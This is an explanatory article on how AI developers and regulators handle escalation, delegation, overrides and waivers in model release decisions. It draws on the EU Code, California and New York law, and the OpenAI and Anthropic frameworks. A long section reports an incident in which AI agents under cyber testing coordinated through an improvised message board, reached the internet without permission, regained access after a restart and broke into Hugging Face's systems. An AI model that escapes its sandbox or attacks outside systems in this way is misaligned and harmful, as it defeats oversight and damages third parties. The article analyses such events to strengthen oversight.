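# Escalation and override procedures for AI release and deployment decisions

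## Who decides whether an AI model is released

A release decision is a decision to start, widen, limit, hold back or withdraw the use of an AI model, inside or outside the company that built it. At the companies that develop the most capable models, these decisions involve the staff who test the model, a group of advisers, senior executives, the board and, in some companies, a trust that elects board members. Governments can also intervene. Escalation and override procedures are the rules for cases that the usual process does not settle because a test result is too close to a limit, the people involved disagree, or the person who should decide is absent or does not act.

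Developers write most of these rules themselves and publish them in safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and decide what safeguards a model needs. These risks include large-scale cyberattacks, help with building biological or chemical weapons, and models that escape their developer's control.

### Release as a series of decisions

A developer makes several release decisions before a public launch. It decides to continue training the model, to let employees use it, and often to give selected outsiders early access. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers to adapt, written by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the template, an imaginary company retests its model at each doubling of effective computing power (a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms), after each later phase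 of training, and before it gives new teams access, gives the model new tools, or uses the model to run significant internal operations. The company then completes a full risk assessment before the market launch.

The limits can differ between development and deployment. Under its first safety framework, OpenAI (2023) could deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, but it could continue developing a model whose risk was "high".

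Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage, and the legal texts treat it unevenly. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the first American state law on the subject, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a company's own employees. It still requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but it does not define "extensively". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces in full on an unofficial website, goes further. Developers can use this voluntary set of commitments to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The glossary in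 the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) counts the developer's own use as "use".

Release to outsiders also happens in steps. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users, widening it gradually as evidence from monitoring comes in, and not offering the model's parameters for download at first. The parameters are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. If the risks stop being acceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A developer that has published the parameters can stop distributing them, but it cannot get the copies back. If a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market enough to require a new risk assessment, it has to finish that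 assessment before customers get the changed version.

### From the test team to the government

Evaluation teams run the tests and usually know best how far to trust a score. An advisory body, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews the results and makes a recommendation, but does not decide. OpenAI created the SAG in 2023 to prepare its leadership and board for safety decisions. An advisory body's recommendation goes to the usual decision-maker, the person or body that makes a given release decision when nothing exceptional happens. For a major launch this is typically the chief executive or another senior executive, and for a small update it may be someone much less senior.

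The board of directors supervises the executives, often through a committee that follows safety matters more closely than the full board can. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company and elects a majority of its board. Like ordinary owners, such a trust has influence mostly through its choice of directors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe one exception, a rule of February 2026. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report that contains the argument.

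Governments may advise companies on release decisions or give them binding orders. The EU Code requires each company to describe whether, and by what process, input from governments influences its decisions to proceed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including the power to recall a model, were to take effect on 2 August 2026.

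### Advising, deciding, overseeing and checking

It helps to separate four roles in a release decision. An adviser supplies evidence and a recommendation. A decider makes the decision that binds the company. An overseer watches how others make decisions and may have the power to intervene. A checker, who is independent of the people running the process, establishes whether it works and whether they followed it. A person's level in the company does not determine what they may do about a release. For example, one board member may be able to stop a launch that another can only ask questions about.

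Measure 8.1 of the EU Code similarly divides the management of "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, into four responsibilities. A company may spread these across its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors in whatever way suits its structure. The Code also describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient, shown here beside plainer names for the roles.

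| Role | Responsibility in the EU Code | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Systemic risk support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Deciding | Systemic risk ownership | The executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product |
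| Overseeing | Systemic risk oversight | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Checking | Systemic risk assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with the support of internal audit staff and, where appropriate, outside auditors |

The arrangement makes the people who build a model responsible for its dangers and assigns someone else to measure them. Smaller companies face lighter requirements. For example, a single board member may take on the oversight. A company does not need two boards, because the Code's glossary allows different people within one management body to perform the executive and supervisory functions.

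The two sets of names don't match perfectly, and the main gap is in who makes the decision. The Code gives risk owners the task of "managing" risks, while Measure 4.2 leaves the choice to proceed to the signatory, meaning the company as a whole. Measure 8.1 doesn't name a person who must make that choice or set a rule for when the chief risk officer objects and the head of product wants to launch. Measure 8.3 lists openly challenging risk decisions as one sign of a healthy culture, but a company could satisfy Measure 8.1 and still let the head of product win every such dispute. The Code does require the company to explain to the EU's AI Office how it reached its decision.

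Most of the large Western developers have accepted these terms. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Six terms and one invented case

Reports about AI companies often use words such as "override" and "bypass" loosely, but the differences matter when judging whether a company followed its rules. In an invented example, a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. On Tuesday the evaluation team reports a score of 48%, and the launch is on Thursday. The chief executive usually makes the decision, an advisory body reviews the evidence, and a board committee oversees the process. Each row below continues the example in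 a different way.

| Term | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Passing a question to a higher level because a rule, a threshold or a disagreement requires it | The framework reserves every score within five points of the limit for the board committee, so the chief executive hands over the question. |
| Delegation | Giving someone else, in advance, the power to decide in one's name within stated limits | In January the chief executive authorised the head of research to approve any model that scores below 50%. The head of research approves this one, and it launches on Thursday. |
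| Override | A decision by someone with the authority to set aside another's decision or recommendation | The advisory body recommends two more weeks of tests. The chief executive, who has the final word, launches on Thursday. |
| Acting in place | Making a decision that belongs to someone else because that person is absent, conflicted, too slow or failing to act | The chief executive is in hospital and has named no deputy. The chair of the board committee postpones the launch. |
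| Bypass | Going ahead without a required review, for instance by declaring that none is needed | The product team labels the new model a minor update, a category exempt from review, and launches it on Thursday. |
| Waiver | Formal permission to skip a requirement in one case, the requirement itself staying in force | The framework requires a second round of tests after so close a score. The executive in charge of the framework signs a permission to omit it for this model, which launches on Thursday. |

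In four of the six versions, the public sees the same outcome, a new model released on Thursday. Only the company's records would show which version took place.

Outsiders can most easily confuse waivers with bypasses, because in both cases a required test or review is not carried out. In a waiver, someone with the authority to excuse the requirement does so and signs for it. In a bypass, nobody excuses the requirement because the product team says it didn't apply, and the team may believe this. It is often unclear whether a model is a "minor update", so a company whose rules let the product team decide alone leaves room for a bypass.

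In both delegation and acting in place, someone other than the usual decision-maker decides. The head of research has a power that the chief executive delegated beforehand, within a limit that a score of 51% would have fallen outside. The committee chair was given no such power and must rely on the chief executive's absence, and perhaps on a company rule about absences. The chair does not override anyone, because the chief executive had not yet decided. Escalation passes a question to someone else without answering it. It may end in an override if the committee stops a launch that the chief executive had already approved, so an override can favour caution as well as speed.

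Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and risk acceptance is a named person's decision to go ahead despite a stated residual risk. In the delegation story the head of research accepts the risk, but in the bypass story nobody does. A score of 48% does not mean that the residual risk is small, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, and a little more effort might have produced 52%. For this reason the EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get around. A company that treated 48% as a plain pass would have trouble reconciling that with the Code.

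### Where the written procedures came from

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy set technical thresholds and committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying it out. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026.

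Governments first took up the idea through voluntary promises. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to common commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American developers. More organisations had joined by February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree in principle to publish a safety framework, to continue developing and deploying a model only if residual risks would stay below thresholds set in advance, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. The sixth commitment, on accountability, is to develop and keep reviewing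 internal governance frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The document does not list the roles and contains no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the commitments at the time but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Those measures came from the EU and from American states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure it is implemented. This duty to comply gives a company's own procedure legal force, so a bypass like the one in the invented case could break the law as well as company policy. Developers can still change their frameworks, but they must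 publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. They can also choose which document serves as the legally required framework. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. A breach of its better-known RSP is therefore not necessarily a breach of the statute.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act's original version would have required developers to designate senior compliance personnel. The amended version instead requires them to publish a framework that describes their internal governance, among other things (Cooley, 2026, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*).

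Illinois came closer to regulating the roles themselves. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or undergo a yearly independent audit until 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including, in the statute's words, the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement the framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act does not otherwise define "internal controls", so the first auditors will have to decide how much power a safety executive needs to count as empowered.

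## How a release question is passed upward

An escalation procedure has to specify which events send a question to a higher level, which documents go with it, who receives them, and how fast that person has to respond. These choices depend on each other, since a careful report does little good if it arrives after the launch or goes to someone who cannot stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about the documents and recipients, but much less about response times.

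Their procedures mostly deal with a model about to reach a new group of users. But OpenAI's escalation failure in the summer of 2026 began in the training and testing of a research model that the company never meant to release.

### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the company's 2023 framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High level of capability in any of these areas needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped the older "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in practice.

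The review starts when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach one of these levels and no earlier Safeguards Report covers the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. An old model under new conditions also counts, for instance when OpenAI publishes its parameters. A small update counts only if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the SAG decides. That rule would have stopped the product team in the invented case from declaring its own model a minor update, but only if somebody had taken the question to the SAG, which the framework doesn't assign anyone to do.

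For a model that falls under the framework, the steps run as follows.

1. The model goes through automated tests. For each test OpenAI has fixed a score in advance, the "indicative threshold", which suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level.
2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with remarks on anything that should affect their interpretation, and send it to the SAG.
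3. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts, laboratory studies or people who try to misuse the model.
4. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the residual risk.
5. The SAG judges whether the protections are enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for the deployment.
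6. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive has designated. That person makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
7. The SSC can review the decision and require reports, and the board can reverse it.

In step 3, the SAG has to weigh all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and not just a test score. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The listed outcomes lean slightly towards caution, because OpenAI describes a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold only for models whose automated scores stayed below the limit. A model that scored above the limit presumably needs a deep dive before the SAG can clear it. With the invented score of 48% against a limit of 50%, the SAG could clear the model at once or ask for more evidence.

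The chief executive or designee also appoints the SAG's members, for one year at a time, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The SAG therefore advises the person who appoints it, and it cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. It can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence and consider that opinion in its review. Under the framework, the SAG must also recommend steps that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk.

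The framework sets no deadline for the SAG's review or the chief executive's answer. Its only provision on speed is a fast track for a severe risk that develops quickly. In ordinary cases, the planned launch date is the only deadline, which puts anyone who wants more tests at a disadvantage.

### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI can move quickly once test results suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments.

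The framework gave less guidance on what to do next. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't include that standard, because OpenAI expected to write it before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI instead worked out its response in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models that the company intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra. The company attributed the slowdown to both the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident, so the pause doesn't clearly show what OpenAI would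 have done under the framework alone.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objects that the company improvised these protections instead of taking them from a standard written in advance. The group says OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and later designated Astra as Critical, still without an updated framework. In early August OpenAI could have replied that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will become Critical, so the objection holds at least in part. The trigger worked, but the people who received the result had no agreed standard to apply to it.

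### Reviews before the launch stage

OpenAI has since placed more of its reviews earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is based on the safety cases already used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

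By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back when the model needed more time to meet its standards. A model is now reviewed before employees use it, which addresses a weakness of procedures that focus mainly on the public launch.

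Under the 2025 framework, the Capabilities Report for every covered model goes to the SAG. The November description is looser, saying that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This wording allows a review to end at a lower level, and OpenAI does not name who would approve the model in that case.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the two together describe its practices. Not For Private Gain reads the newer document as one that exists to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU Code, applies largely to models deployed externally, and leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging capability thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient. If that reading is right, OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic with its separate compliance framework, and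 steps 3 and 5 of the chain rest on OpenAI's own promise.

### Anthropic's move to regular Risk Reports

OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's RSP. Under the versions of the RSP that applied from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's reports went to the chief executive and the RSO. The process was similar to OpenAI's in that a threshold triggered the escalation, which ended with a few senior people.

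Anthropic also used the calendar as a trigger, with a new round of tests due every three months. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A calendar rule is hard to evade because anyone can check whether a deadline has passed, but a team can still meet the deadline with poor tests. The same review found that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer the policy described. An executive would notice these flaws only by reading the report closely or if the testers pointed them out.

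Thresholds also became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to set out the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals, and how it had reduced them. But Anthropic admitted that the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than that one. The company would therefore write the report if staff agreed that a new model was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, even if they disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold.

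Under version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, whether or not one of them has just crossed a threshold. This suits dangers that build up gradually or come from several models together. But a report on all the models may not come out when Anthropic is deciding about a particular one, so the policy also provides for updates on individual models outside the regular cycle. Anthropic refined this arrangement in version 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 followed in July.

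More people outside management also receive the reports. Version 3.2, of April 2026, requires Anthropic to brief the LTBT regularly. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Before this version, the trust's only formal role in these reports was the joint approval with the board introduced in February. Regular briefings matter because a trust informed only when executives disagree may not hear about a bad decision they all support.

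Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if no rule requires one. An employee who wants to delay a model can therefore argue from the evidence without first showing that the model crossed a threshold, although the amendment does not require anyone to respond.

### Routes for employees who disagree

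Both companies have a separate route for staff who think that colleagues or managers have broken the rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how it is being carried out. The company promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action if they are justified. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Before a launch, the right to request this summary may be more useful than the right to report, since it lets someone outside the review compare the advice with the decision.

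Anthropic revised its equivalent policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The revision adds channels for reporting possible breaches of the RSP and lets employees make informal inquiries about potential violations. An employee who is unsure whether a skipped test broke the RSP can ask without accusing a colleague, and the company may learn of a problem that nobody would have reported formally. The policy's title also refers to protection against retaliation, which matters most to staff whose manager made the disputed decision.

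These routes have two limits. OpenAI's framework does not require a launch to wait while the company investigates a report, so an employee's concern may be confirmed only after the model is in use. A route for reporting violations also suits people who can name the broken rule. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely during a test may have no rule to cite and may not think of the observation as a complaint. OpenAI staff were in roughly that position in May 2026.

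### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. The break-in therefore happened during the kind of test that supplies evidence for a Capabilities Report, before the SAG had any recommendation to make. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its summary of the same date, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

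| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow | The company did not yet understand the wider implications |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
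| 5 July | After heavy agent activity had put an internal service out of action, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and made repairs |
| 7 July | No new warning recorded | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test runs and investigating more widely |
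| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and made its involvement public the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Staff had seen the first warning sign more than six weeks before the break-in, and exactly two weeks before it, on-call staff had judged that the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

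The late-May observation is the clearest failure to escalate. OpenAI identifies the observers only as "an internal team", and says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. So one part of the company had relevant knowledge for about six weeks that the people who most needed it lacked. This could have happened without anyone breaking a rule, since no published threshold covered agents that left each other notes, and the team may have thought the behaviour was an oddity of training.

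The judgment of 27 June is harder to explain that way, because the responders had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test. According to the technical report, they linked it to a test that was using the internal service as a message board. If they understood this at the time, the information did not reach their leaders over the following eight days. But OpenAI wrote that description after reconstructing the events, so it may partly reflect hindsight. The responders plausibly gave their advice because network probing is expected in a hacking test, so the link to the test may have made the alert look less alarming. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff "advised" but did not name anyone who then decided that the test should continue, so it may have continued simply because nobody decided to stop it.

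By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, and OpenAI's staff responded to it as a security breach. They closed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests started again two days later. By the next day the agents had regained access to the internet. The models' behaviour might itself have been a reason to keep the tests stopped, but OpenAI says that nobody had yet grasped the broader implications. The published account does not identify who approved the restart. OpenAI now plans to clarify several powers, including "approving restoration", which suggests that responsibility for it was not clear enough in July.

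OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, saying in its summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) contributed to the incident. The two documents of 26 August differ slightly in tone, with the technical report saying that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response and the summary saying that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

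### What the board committee knew

The public does not know when the SSC first heard of the problem. In its first announcement, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee would oversee the review of the incident. The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance, which includes the SAG and the SSC. Both statements concern the committee's role after the break-in, so it remains unclear whether anyone told it about the events of late May, 27 June or 5 July as they happened. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the public did not know whether the committee had been informed of the earlier failures or had played any role before the attack, and called on OpenAI to disclose this.

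Management could have told the committee nothing until July without necessarily breaking the written rules. The 2025 framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from management, but does not require management to notify it of an incident within a fixed time. The committee can obtain almost anything it knows to ask for, but to learn of the incident in June, its members would have had to ask about agents leaving notes in a testing system. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee consists of part-time board members, and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to support its oversight. Even if management had warned the committee promptly, someone would have needed the time and technical knowledge to see why the warning mattered.

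METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published their own analysis of the incident on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack and the day the tests resumed, but not the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June or the response of 5 July. The public account of those judgments therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which made them.

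A lawsuit may reveal more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it ignored or missed signs before the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These are still allegations, but if the state's lawyers obtain internal messages from June and July, those messages could show whether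 the on-call staff asked anyone more senior before giving their advice.

### Stopping first and asking later

OpenAI's new rules change both the speed of escalation and the burden of proof. Under the procedure it described on 18 August, automated detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the model has likely violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of the concern arising.

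On 27 June the on-call staff concluded that a stop was unnecessary. Under the new rule they would have needed to show that the alert was false, and they had just confirmed that the activity was real. The rule would probably have led to a pause, but only if the system had ranked the alert among the most serious. The early signals of 2026 were ambiguous, and such a procedure could fail again when ranking an ambiguous signal.

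The planned triggers therefore matter as much as the 30-minute limit. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was developing a severity scale for model behaviour, with a required response at each level. The behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover what the team saw in late May. The company also plans to specify which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. In August most of this was still a plan, and OpenAI did not say which severity level would require telling the board committee.

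Better detectors solve a smaller part of the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, and the company accepts using a large amount of extra computing power for it, about 20% on top of what the monitored models use. But its staff had noticed relevant behaviour weeks before that. An earlier page helps only if the person who receives it can recognise the danger and has the authority to act.

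The pause rule gives that authority to the paged staff, who can end an experiment without first getting an executive's approval. For the most urgent cases, OpenAI has therefore largely replaced escalation with delegation. It is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers a page. Executives would then presumably face the question later, when someone wants to restart the run. They would be under less time pressure, and the model would stay stopped by default.

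### The dispute over the preparedness team

The chain also depends on the people who write the reports. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated that account and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

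The two sides agree on more than the word "disbanded" suggests. According to Constantin, neither disputes that OpenAI assigned responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. These areas match the subjects of the Preparedness Framework, which does not specify which team must compile a Capabilities Report. Specialists close to the work may also write better reports. Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. On paper, the head of safety and the SAG are responsible for assembling it.

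OpenAI's own account of the summer gives that worry some support. The company wrote in the technical report that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. One team saw the behaviour in late May, and another group dealt with the damage in early July. When work is divided by subject, it is more important to assign someone to compare such observations before they amount to a formal finding.

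## Delegation and acting in place of the usual decision-maker

Even when a release question reaches the right level, someone other than the usual decision-maker may decide it. The chief executive may have delegated the decision in advance, or someone may have to act in the chief executive's place because of urgency, absence, a conflict of interest or a failure to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers delegation in a few short clauses and hardly covers acting in the chief executive's place. Outsiders still don't know who made most of the company's decisions in August and September 2026, when it paused training, restarted it and released its first model at the Critical level.

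### What OpenAI's framework delegates

OpenAI gives final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive "or a person designated by them". The framework sets no limits on who the designee may be, how dangerous a model that person may approve, or how long the delegation lasts. In the invented case, anyone could tell whether an approval was valid because the head of research could approve only models that scored below 50%, but OpenAI's clause provides no such test.

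The same definition applies wherever leadership appears in the framework, so a designee could also appoint the SAG's members and chair. The text does not separate these powers, so an executive in charge of a product could in principle choose the advisers and then rule on their advice.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning, and to publish its reasoning for major deployments. It doesn't promise to record who made the final decision or when the chief executive designated that person. The framework doesn't specify whether the chief executive is accountable for a designee's mistake, though the board would presumably think so, since it chose the chief executive, who chose the designee.

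The chair's power to decide for the SAG prevents deadlock. This power matters little for deployments, on which the SAG only recommends, but it matters more when the group has to settle whether an ambiguous model falls under the framework. If members disagree, the chair alone can rule that the model is outside the framework, and no Capabilities Report has to follow. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, but leadership appoints each chair. The framework doesn't require a record of dissent, so the file might not show whether a recommendation was unanimous or made by the chair over objections.

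Reusing an earlier approval is delegation in a looser sense, because a decision about one model is applied to another. OpenAI expects most deployments to rely largely on existing safeguards. A smaller or adjusted version of a model that stayed below the High level normally needs no extra measures, unless there is reason to think the new version is much more capable. Someone has to make that judgment before the new model has its own report, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require a record of that judgment.

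OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for Astra, shows how widely a company can apply one assessment. In the month Astra launched, OpenAI added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Readers can at least see from the appendices which assessment the company built on. The card's change log doesn't record whether the SAG reviewed dots separately, although "significant new features" can bring an existing model back under the framework.

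An earlier approval is reliable only for the uses the approvers considered, and long-running tasks can fall outside those uses even when the underlying model is familiar. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, so they paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

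### Urgency and the fast-track clause

Under the fast-track clause, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because staff learn something new about a model's safety. The SAG's chair should also coordinate any immediate response with leadership.

The clause speeds up the SAG's advice but leaves the decision with leadership, so the chair cannot use it to halt a training run or withdraw a model. OpenAI doesn't specify who may request the fast track, how quickly "urgently" means, or what the chair should do if nobody in leadership answers. The clause applies when a danger is growing, so a rival's surprise launch would not qualify. Executives who want to launch quickly would not need the clause, because they can decide without the SAG.

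OpenAI hasn't said whether it used the fast track for Astra. The speed of its announcement in early August would fit.

Company law helps a board act quickly but does less for anyone below it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose General Corporation Law lets directors meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. Companies there may also adopt emergency bylaws for catastrophes that prevent a quorum of directors from assembling. These bylaws would seldom apply to a misbehaving model, because a quorum could usually still assemble.

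### An unreachable chief executive

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment on a Saturday night while the chief executive is on a long flight. If the chief executive has named a designee whose role covers the case, that person decides. Otherwise, no one is designated to decide, because the framework has no order of succession. The board can mandate a different course of action, but only once a director knows about the problem. Until February 2026, Anthropic sent its reports to both the chief executive and the RSO, so at least a second senior person had read the evidence.

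It is unclear whether the decision to stop a test belongs to the chief executive. The framework reserves "go/no-go" decisions on deployment for leadership, but stopping a test may not be one of them, and engineers may already have the authority to do it as part of running the system. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has largely settled the question by delegating the decision to paged staff under its 30-minute pause rule.

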